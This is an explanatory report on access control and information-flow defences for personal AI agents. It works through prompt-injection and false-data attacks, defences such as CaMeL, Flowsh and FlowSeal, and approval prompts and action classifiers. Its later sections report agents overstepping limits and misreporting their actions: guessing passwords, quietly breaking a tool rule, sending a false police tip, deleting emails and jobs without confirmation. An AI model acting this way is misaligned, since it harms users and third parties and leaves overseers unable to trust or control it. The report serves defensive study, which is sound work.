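| Mail | Read this year's messages from listed clinics, pharmacies and the insurer |
| Cloud drive | Read the receipts folder |
| Bank | Read this year's card payments |
| Sending | Send one email to the insurer's claims address |
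| Expiry | Lose all access once the email has gone, or after 24 hours |

Gmail can't issue a token like this, so a separate program, often called a broker, has to hold the broad tokens and enforce the grant. The agent sends its requests to the broker and never holds the tokens. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that keep credentials away from the agent this way.

If the planted invoice comes from an unknown address, the broker doesn't return it, so the agent never reads the instruction. If the attacker sends it from the dentist's hijacked account, the agent does read it and may try to email the bank data to the attacker. The broker refuses to send the email because the grant doesn't cover that recipient. This removes one of Willison's three conditions for theft, a way to send data out, at least for email.

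The broker would still let the agent put the false invoice into the claim, because both the sender and the recipient are on the list. It would also let the agent send the insurer a record of every card payment of the year. To prevent that, the broker would need label checks, which track where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

Few users would write a grant like this themselves. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software can work out the permissions from the wording of a task. He used 600 requests from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading email or a database. He weighted each permission by its risk and measured an agent's exposure by adding up the weights of its permissions. Compared with giving agents every permission, restricting them to what their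 department might need reduced exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

However, with the small model, 21% of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% figure includes these wrongly removed permissions as improvements. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the predictor, only 11% of tasks lost a needed permission, but 42% got one they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system that blocks tasks should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10% of them, and neither model met this limit. Permission to read email was among the three that the small model most often granted unnecessarily. Even when a task needed that permission, granting it could give the agent access to the whole mailbox, because the permissions in the test were about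 as broad as Gmail's scopes.

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, checks the details of each action. Every service involved receives the text of the user's task and uses a language model once to turn it into a rule for the request it should expect. Ordinary code then applies the rule. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't alter it. If that balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to pay someone else, Chase stops the payment and asks the user.

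The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 improper requests that changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 requests. When the tasks were fully specified, all 100 ran without the user being asked anything. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran this way, and the other 29 left out a detail or referred to instructions in another document.

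The medical claim belongs with those 29, because the mail service can't determine from "every medical expense" which messages the agent should open. PAuth could still limit the agent to the insurer's address if the user states it. PAuth also creates its own privacy problem, because each service receives the text of the task, so the bank would learn that its customer is collecting medical bills.

### Telling the agent from its user

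When an agent emails an insurer from the user's account, the message appears to come from the user. If the claim is wrong, neither the insurer nor the user can easily show which decisions were the user's and which were the agent's. If the agent had its own identity, a service could recognise it as a separate party acting for a named person. The service could then log the agent's actions separately, forbid some of them, or revoke its access without locking the user out.

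*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent's configuration, the running process, and the authority that someone has delegated to it. Confusing them leads to poor protection. For example, a certificate can prove which process is running, but a planted email can change what that process does next without affecting the certificate. A token can record delegation by naming the user as the source of the authority and the agent as the actor.

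Agents can also delegate to other agents. If the main agent asks a second one to go through the bank data, the second should get less access than the first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests limits as narrow as read-only access to specific rows, such as the payments to clinics. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that use cryptography to stop a later holder from widening the permissions. The second agent then can't get more access than the first had, though the first agent's access may itself have been poorly chosen.

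Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the available standards in April 2026:

| Standard or document | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets one program act for a user | No support for chains of agents |
| SPIFFE | Short-lived proof of which process is running | No rules on what the process may do |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools, with OAuth support | Leaves out identity |
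| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Lets agents find each other and verify signed descriptions | Leaves permissions to other standards |
| IETF AIMS draft | Combines existing standards for agents | Unfinished security sections |
| NIST concept paper | Names five areas for work | No guidance on implementation |

Organisations are further behind in practice. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. A service can't distinguish between agents that use the same key, or between an agent and a person using it.

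OAuth is nearly adequate for a single agent working for a single person, because it handles one step of delegation well. A harder problem is that no standard lets a service verify that the user intended what the agent did. If an agent sent a therapist's note to an insurer, even a perfect identity system would show the insurer only that the user's agent sent it, not whether the user wanted it sent.

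### Access that the agent acquires midway

Permissions granted at the start cover only the accounts the user already has. To file an insurance claim, the agent may have to register on the insurer's website, and the new login might also let it see a partner's claims and change the account that receives the payout. The user agreed to the registration, but nobody decided whether the agent should have these extra permissions.

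Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose a second authorization decision when an agent acquires a new login. A broker quarantines the login so the agent can't use it, then queries the provider for the login's permissions and compares them with the grant. If the permissions fit the grant, the agent gets a reference that works only through the broker, which checks each later use.

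The paper's main example is an agent with permission to spend $20 on a read-only computer in the cloud. The payment is correct, but the provider returns an administrator's credential. The second decision would catch this problem, which a spending limit would miss. A refund returns the money but may leave the credential working.

In tests with five types of resource, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected it to Docker, a common program for running software in isolation. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. They wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the design works as specified, but not how well it would work with a real insurer.

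The design also needs reliable information from the provider about what each login permits. Zhu and Wang audited 32 items from five sources, and none supplied all of this information. Until services publish it, a harness can do little more than block new accounts or have the user approve each one.

### Narrow permissions and open-ended tasks

Salha-Galvan and Xu's argument that privacy is a property of the whole system implies that checking each permission separately is not enough. Salha-Galvan and Xu describe four ways in which a personalised system can leak:

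- It can access or transmit data that the task doesn't need.
- It can infer a sensitive fact that the user never stated.
- Its behaviour can reveal such a fact to an observer.
- Several harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret in combination.

Access control mainly limits which data an agent can reach. If an agent is handling a medical claim for a user's daughter, its calendar, bank and mail permissions could each be reasonable, while the combined data shows when her therapy began and how often she goes. Salha-Galvan and Xu therefore want audits to follow information across components and over many sessions. They also want auditors to measure usefulness together with privacy, since a system with no access to user data would be private but useless.

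Tight scopes can block an open-ended task because nobody knows at the start what it will need. Zhou and Zhang count this among the basic difficulties of agent access control, since an agent may discover a resource only after examining earlier results. The physiotherapist might send bills through a payment company that the user has never heard of. A grant limited to known clinics would hide those bills, and the agent would report a plausible total that is too low. In Noyan's test, a fifth of tasks lost a permission they needed, even though each came with a written description. The rate could well be higher for open-ended tasks.

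*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent should judge what it may access as part of its own reasoning, instead of being limited by an external gate. This could handle the unexpected payment company, but it gives the decision back to a model that a planted email can mislead, so it makes sense as an addition to fixed limits and not as a replacement.

A better compromise is to set separate limits on searching and sending. The agent needs broad access to search, because the receipts could be anywhere. But the user knows from the start that the claim goes to one insurer, so allowing the agent to send only to that insurer would barely hinder the task. The agent could also search in stages, first seeing only senders and subject lines, then asking the broker for the messages that look relevant. It would miss a receipt with an uninformative subject line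 unless it asked for more, and a user who gets many such requests may start approving them without reading them. The provider would still receive every message the agent opens, and the insurer would still receive whatever the agent attaches.

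## How a system can track private data and block improper transfers

A broker has to check the email's contents as well as its destination to keep a whole year of card payments out of the claim. Information flow control does this by labelling data with its source and permitted readers, then checking the labels before the data leaves. The check runs in ordinary code, so it should work even when a planted invoice has completely deceived the model.

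### A planner that reads no documents and a reader that has no tools

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a design he first proposed in 2023 that divides the agent's work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools. Emails go only to the reader, which has no tools and stores each result under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The planner can use that name in later steps without access to the text it refers to.

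For the medical claim, the planner requests a mailbox search, and the harness gives the results to the reader. The reader extracts the dates, clinics and amounts, and the planner has the harness put them in an email to the insurer. If a planted invoice contains an instruction to forward the bank statements, only the reader receives it. The reader has no tool for opening or sending files, so it can't forward the statements even if it follows the instruction.

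Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose the user says the insurer's address is in its last letter. The planner has to get the address from the reader, and a planted instruction can make the reader return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the plan the user wanted but sends the claim to the attacker.

### How CaMeL runs a request

The same researchers tried to close this gap with CaMeL, a system they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its planner turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For the medical claim, a simplified program might look like this:

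```
bills = search_mail("invoice receipt clinic", since="1 January")
table = ask_reader("List the date, clinic and amount of each bill", bills)
send_email(to=insurer_address, body=table, attachments=bills)
```

A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and labels every value. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The reader made the table from the bills, so the table inherits their labels.

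Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function. The policy receives the tool's name, its inputs and their labels, and either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. For example, a policy could allow every mailbox search but allow emails only to trusted addresses. If an address came from a letter and isn't on the user's list, the interpreter can ask the user before sending the email.

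Documents can still influence what the program does. For example, the planner might write a branch that attaches itemised bills if the insurer asks for them in its letter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can select one of the branches in the plan but can't add a new one. If the plan has no step for opening bank statements, a planted invoice can't add one.

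The design also improves privacy when there is no attacker. The planner's provider receives only the request, and Willison notes that the reader could be a smaller model on the user's own computer. The sixty emails from the search would then never reach an AI company.

### The label rules, applied to the claim

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, set out the usual rules for combining labels. If a system combines a trusted value with an untrusted one, the result is untrusted. The permitted readers of the result are those who may read every source. For two sources *x* and *y*:

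readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The system allows a transfer if the recipient is permitted to read the data and no untrusted text influenced the choice of action or recipient. An email's contents can still include untrusted text, because otherwise the agent could never forward a bill.

Suppose the documents have these labels:

| Document | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
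|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapist's invoice | No | User, physiotherapist, insurer |
| Bank statement | No, since payees write some of its text | User, bank |
| Therapist's note about the daughter | No | User, therapist |
| Planted invoice | No | User, unknown sender |

The system allows an email to the insurer that contains only the physiotherapist's invoice, provided the user supplied the insurer's address. If the planted invoice leads the agent to send the bank statement to the unknown sender, the transfer fails both conditions, because the sender isn't permitted to read the statement and untrusted text determined the action.

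The rules can also catch the agent's own mistakes. If the agent attaches the therapist's note to the claim, the system blocks the email because only the user is allowed to read both the note and the physiotherapist's invoice. This works only if the note and the therapist's bill have separate labels. If the system labels whole email threads, the two share a label, and the system either blocks both or releases both.

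The same calculation can block a correct claim. Suppose the agent checks the bank statement to confirm that the user paid the physiotherapist. Here too, only the user is allowed to read both the invoice and the statement, so the system blocks the claim, although the user wants the insurer to have proof of payment. This happens even if no line of the statement appears in the email, because the labels track what the agent used, not what it wrote. The user could approve the release, or a developer could label each payment separately and let the insurer read the payments to clinics.

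The second condition can also block proper transfers. If the insurer writes that its claims address has changed, the new address comes from an email and is therefore untrusted. The system can't use it without asking, because an attacker could have written the same email.

Because of these rules, label checks work better with a separate planner. *SPA* (2026) describes FIDES, a system that combines the labels of everything its planner has seen and checks each tool call against the combined label. If FIDES's planner opened the dentist's invoice itself, its context would become untrusted, and a strict policy would block every email it tried to send afterwards. CaMeL's planner stays trusted because it never opens the invoice.

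Some systems relax the rules. The policy that Kim and colleagues tested lets data out if either condition holds, so private data can go to anyone as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted. This still stops prompt injection, but an agent that has read only trusted files could send them to the wrong person by mistake.

### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on ordinary tasks in simulated email, cloud drive, banking, travel and Slack accounts. It hides attackers' instructions in the data that tools return, then records whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it does what the attacker wanted. CaMeL's developers wrote in 2025 that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo.

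*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections still counted as successes in tests of CaMeL. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's developers considered this attack outside the system's scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

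Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL again on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. Not every run under attack finished, so the last column covers only those that did:

| Model and setting | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
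| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The percentages are imprecise because there were so few tasks, but the drop is large for both models. The policies seem like a poor tradeoff here, since they prevented a handful of attacks but stopped almost half of the work the agent would otherwise have finished.

However, AgentDojo's original attacks have become a weak test. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), only 0.2% of them succeeded against GPT-5.2 without any added defence. The researchers therefore wrote 108 attacks that contain false data instead of instructions. For example, an attacker's email might include punctuation that imitates the mail tool's format for listing messages. The model then reads the message as two emails, the second apparently from someone the user trusts.

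These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies, because the reader accepted the false data. CaMeL's strictest setting stopped all of them but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. With the normal policies, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped the "untrusted" label when the reader extracted a value. This kind of bug is easy to miss because the agent appears to work normally.

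Agents often write and run small programs, and nobody can reliably predict which files such a program will open. Kim and colleagues built Flowsh, which monitors the files and network connections a program uses and updates the labels while the program runs. Flowsh holds changes to files until they pass a check. It also checks network requests before sending them, even those that only read a web page.

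The researchers ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. In separate attack runs, they gave the attacker complete control of the model's output once the planted text reached the model, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists the planted text. None of 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh, while all 51 succeeded against an unrestricted agent.

Flowsh completed 58.8% of the office task runs without asking anyone for approval, compared with 94.1% for the unrestricted agent. It completed all 24 runs in which the task did not combine untrusted and private data, but only 6 of the 27 (22.2%) in which it did. When a simulated approver who never made a mistake answered its requests, it completed 21 of those 27 (77.8%), making about two and a half requests per completed run.

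The medical claim belongs to this difficult group because the bills come from outsiders and the bank statements are private, so label checks probably won't let an agent file it unattended. But they can reduce how often the agent needs approval. Across all the office tasks, Flowsh required 1.2 approvals per completed run, compared with 6.7 for an agent that requested approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

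### FlowSeal and people who talk the agent into a disclosure

An outsider can also obtain private data by making an ordinary-looking request. Shim, Karim and colleagues tested three such attacks in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), none of which uses prompt injection. In their example, an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife wants to learn it.

She can create a shared page in the note-taking app Notion and ask the agent to fill in its section, so that the disclosure looks like teamwork. She can also list true and false statements about him and ask the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the remaining statements reveal the diagnosis. Finally, she can request the details on a shared page and ask by email only for the one-word reply "completed".

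The researchers tried these attacks on an agent with prompt instructions to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. FlowSeal, their own system, adds a check in code. Someone first lists the sensitive records, who owns them and who may read them, or software infers this information from contacts and access lists. FlowSeal tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share. If the recipient lacks permission for some of those records, a separate model compares them with the outgoing text and returns only "safe" or "blocked". That model is not given the conversation in which the outsider tried to persuade the agent.

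| Attack | Sensitive items leaked with the consent prompt | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request between email and a page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts filled with invented data, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent with PrivacyChecker and none from an agent with FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker is a defence in which a model gives advice but can't block a transfer.

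FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the 75.9% of the best prompt-based defence. But those requests required no private information, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a medical claim. A more relevant test used legitimate requests for sensitive records that the owner would agree to share if asked. FlowSeal made only 32.7% of these disclosures, while four other defences made between 61.0% and 85.6%. Its agent also asked for consent less often. An agent like this might withhold bills that the user's insurer needs to process a claim.

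FlowSeal also depends on a model's judgment. Shim and colleagues prove that protected records can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers "safe". When they replaced that model with one that approved everything, the shared-page attack leaked 24.9% of the items, and with one that blocked everything, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. The system also leaked a health detail that nobody had registered, and rephrased information sometimes got past the check.

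### PrivacyFlow and the consequences of sharing

A list of permitted readers can't cover every situation, so *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) has the agent judge from context what is appropriate to share. Before it acts, the agent rates the sensitivity of the data, traces where the data came from and why, and considers what the recipient already knows. It then simulates what the recipient could infer and what harm might follow. Depending on the result, it shares less, refuses or asks the user.

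Tracking private data can catch leaks that a search for forbidden facts would miss. If an agent emails the user's employer about an appointment every Tuesday at a certain clinic, the employer may guess the treatment even though the email doesn't name it.

The researchers tested PrivacyFlow on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, involving email, calendars, notes and social media posts. This benchmark shares the name PrivacyBench with a different one by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of people who may know it, and the agent has to infer that list from the documents.

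Ordinary agents built on six models avoided improper disclosures in 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of six-task sequences. Most of this gap comes from errors accumulating over the sequence. If errors were independent, an agent that avoided them in 89.5% of tasks would complete six tasks without one about 51% of the time. PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a violation by 22 to 55 percentage points, while a privacy instruction in the prompt changed the single-task rate by at most 3.2 points.

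These are large improvements against ordinary mistakes, but PrivacyFlow doesn't offer the kind of guarantee CaMeL aims for. The model doing the reasoning reads the documents, so a planted email could mislead it. The main tests didn't include such an attack. A system could combine the two approaches by letting a model suggest who may read the data and having an interpreter enforce those limits. Planted text could still influence the suggestions, so the user or a fixed rule would have to confirm any new recipient.

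### Who writes the policies

Label checks depend on accurate labels and sound policies. Users have to specify and maintain the policies, as CaMeL's developers acknowledge, and few people would write one for an insurance claim. Even Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through.

Automatic labels help only partly. Software that copied the permitted readers from the header of the physiotherapist's email would list only the physiotherapist and the user, so it would block the claim to the insurer. An example configuration for Flowsh treats any file without a label as untrusted and readable only by the user. This default is safe, but every photographed receipt in the cloud drive would need a new label or an approval.

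A language model can also write the policies. Progent is a system that restricts tool calls according to such policies. When Choi and colleagues tested it, 22.2% of their false-data attacks still succeeded, but it completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks, far more than strict CaMeL did. A user might reasonably prefer Progent for documents less important than bank statements.

Some rules can't be enforced by checking one tool call at a time. For example, a user might want the agent to delete its copies of the bank statements before it finishes. The agent would break this rule by skipping a step, so no individual call would violate it. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with software that checks every path through the plan before it runs. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends that path back to the planner as an example to fix.

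### When the plan depends on a document

The planner writes its program before anyone has read the documents, but an insurer's letter may determine what the agent must do. The letter might require a referral for physiotherapy, a form for claims above a certain amount and a separate claim for each family member. The planner can write branches only for requirements it predicts. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of the split. It also notes that an attacker can use false content to steer the program into a harmful branch that the planner wrote for a different case.

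Hiding a file from the planner may not protect the agent if the planner writes a plan that follows whatever the file says. In tests by Garby and colleagues, one banking task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner, which never saw the file, wrote a loop that could call any of the tools according to the file's contents. With the policies off, this let an attacker control the agent through the file.

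Garby and colleagues built an agent that can explicitly declare an untrusted value trustworthy when the task requires it. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both runs, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No label can distinguish the genuine instructions from the false ones here, because both come from the same file.

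Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs make agents more secure by preventing them from doing arbitrary tasks. The researchers openly accept this trade-off. An agent built only for insurance claims could follow a fixed set of steps that its developer has examined, but people want personal agents largely because they can handle requests that no developer foresaw.

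Splitting the work among several agents creates another weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a main agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An instruction planted in the database reached the main agent as untrusted data, but the main agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

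The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so that the data keeps its labels. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with the fix. The 0.2% rate is low, but an attacker who knows how the agents pass on their work could target the weakness that the fix removes.

### What still gets through

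An agent allowed to send a document to the insurer can disclose more than the claim needs. If the label on the physiotherapist's invoice lists the insurer as a reader, the agent can send the whole invoice, including a diagnosis that the insurer didn't ask for. The label records only who may see the information, while contextual integrity also considers the terms on which people share it. A developer could label each line of the invoice separately, but someone would then have to decide who may read each line.

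Information can also leak through which steps a program runs. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a variable called "rich" starts as true, and the program changes it to false only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as private, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The program can then use the variable to decide whether to send an email. An attacker would have trouble exploiting this gap in CaMeL's tracking, because the planner writes the program without reading the attacker's text. Garby and colleagues wrote computer-checked proofs to rule out such errors in their own system.

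False content is harder to deal with because it can do damage without any improper transfer. Choi and colleagues describe attacks that add a false payment to a list of transactions before the agent calculates the total. A false invoice could inflate the medical claim in the same way, even if the agent follows the right plan and emails the right insurer.

The researchers' version of CaMeL also checked untrusted data before it entered the agent's answer, which helps explain why the strict setting stopped every attack but completed so few tasks. For the medical claim, a rule against untrusted data in the answer would leave the table empty, since every bill comes from someone else. The system could instead mark the total as untrusted, but it would have to do so whether or not the total was correct.

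## How agents exceed their task, and what approval prompts prevent

Label checks control where private data goes, but an agent can do harm without sending data to the wrong place. Even without an attacker, it might delete the user's receipts after copying them into a table, or guess passwords for the insurer's website. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways this happens. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes steps the user would not approve, such as using a password it came across. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as assuming that only the user needs a shared resource.

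### When something blocks the agent's way

In many documented cases, agents exceed their task after something blocks their work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes an early version that accidentally lost its login to a service during an evaluation. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, then found another way in that someone had left open. In another case, a nearly final version had clear instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line tools. When its permitted tool couldn't open a page, the model noted the rule in its reasoning, argued that it didn't apply, and used a command-line tool without telling the user.

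Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt. If an insurer's website rejected a large file, an agent handling a medical claim might similarly put the user's bank statements on a public file-sharing site and send the insurer a link.

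Agents have also done such things on other people's websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that protected data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the agent's tool for fetching pages

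Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a page about an unsolved homicide. It posed as a witness who had seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police said that the tip was flagged as spam and that nobody investigated it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. A list of forbidden actions omits whatever its author doesn't foresee. Someone who wrote one for the medical claim might prohibit payments and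 deletions but forget that the insurer's website also has a form for filing complaints.

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, according to Anthropic's June system card. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. If that is right, the model doesn't simply misunderstand what it is allowed to do, and clearer rules would not solve the whole problem.

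Such behaviour seems to be rare. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the Opus 5 outputs it monitored internally. If a task takes a hundred outputs, that rate implies an attempt in at most about 1% of tasks. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's staff don't use Claude the way a household would, and the monitoring may have missed some attempts.

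An agent working around a restriction is a realistic concern for someone with a medical claim, because the agent that tried to publish the internal report was doing ordinary work. This is milder than the misbehaviour in Anthropic's more serious cybersecurity incidents. In September, Anthropic argued that such misbehaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, which is plausible for hacking.

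### When an instruction to wait fails

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from Summer Yue's main inbox against her instructions. Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox before she connected it to her larger main one. She couldn't stop the deletions from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting the agent.

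The likely cause was compaction, in which the harness summarises earlier text when the context is nearly full. Yue reported that her instruction to wait was lost this way. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says she had already tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction. If so, weeks of good behaviour there revealed little about how the agent would behave in the real inbox.

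Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200, while Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

An agent can also remember a rule but wrongly reason that its action complies. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn, and that earlier approvals did not carry over. The model quoted the reminder, decided that the user's previous request to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough, and deleted 120 jobs. In the same set of about 3,200 test sessions, Opus 5 took reckless actions much less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but ignored explicit constraints about as often.

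In both cases, the requirement to wait was only text in the context, so it worked only if the model retained and applied it. A harness that blocks the delete tool until the user presses a button would still block it after the model had lost the rule. Similarly, a message telling an agent to stop is more text for the model to interpret, while a stop button in the harness can end the agent's tool calls.

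### Why people approve almost everything

With an approval prompt, the harness shows the user a tool call and waits for their approval before running it. This could prevent most of the harm described above, but only if the user reads the prompt.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of these prompts; an earlier figure was 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

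People asked to approve dangerous commands rejected them only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that people had approved, while people rejected only six that it had allowed.

The testers had no projects or files of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than someone about to send their own bank statements. A computer command is also harder to judge than a request to send three named files to an insurer, and Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product. The decline over a session is still a serious concern for the medical claim, because if the agent asks before opening each of sixty emails, the most important request, to send the claim, comes last, when the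 user is paying the least attention.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts disabled.

People pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. They probably reject many of these plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they noticed a danger. But the rejections show that people do read plans, perhaps because a plan appears once and explains what the agent intends to do.

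### A classifier in place of the user

In auto mode, an action classifier, rather than the user, decides most approvals. Anthropic made this mode the default in Claude Code in August, and announced in October that most of its apps would soon start new sessions in auto mode for customers on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A user who never changes the setting may therefore not be asked for approval before the agent sends their claim.

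In Claude Code, the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check by the classifier. The classifier checks everything else, including web requests and calls to outside services. This suits programming, where a record of earlier versions makes edits easy to undo, but it does little to protect privacy, because an agent could read every bank statement in the folder without review.

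The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and document contents, which could contain planted instructions. The classifier therefore can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to email an address that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the address came from the insurer's letter or the agent made it up.

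The classifier has two stages, the first of which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the action at length and can reverse that decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process. But the second stage also released some harmful actions, raising the share that got through from 6.6% to 17% among 52 overeager actions from real sessions.

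How many harmful actions the classifier misses depends greatly on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios from running software systems | 81% |

The last result comes from an outside stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the test's risky actions were file edits, which the classifier never checks, and the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% is not an estimate for everyday use. The 17% is more relevant to an ordinary errand, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. After the safety company Apollo Research shared attacks that had got past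 it, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Opus 5 made the same mistake when it deleted the 120 jobs. An agent could just as easily misread "Sort out my medical claim", which covers an email to the insurer but probably not one to the user's employer asking for a missing form.

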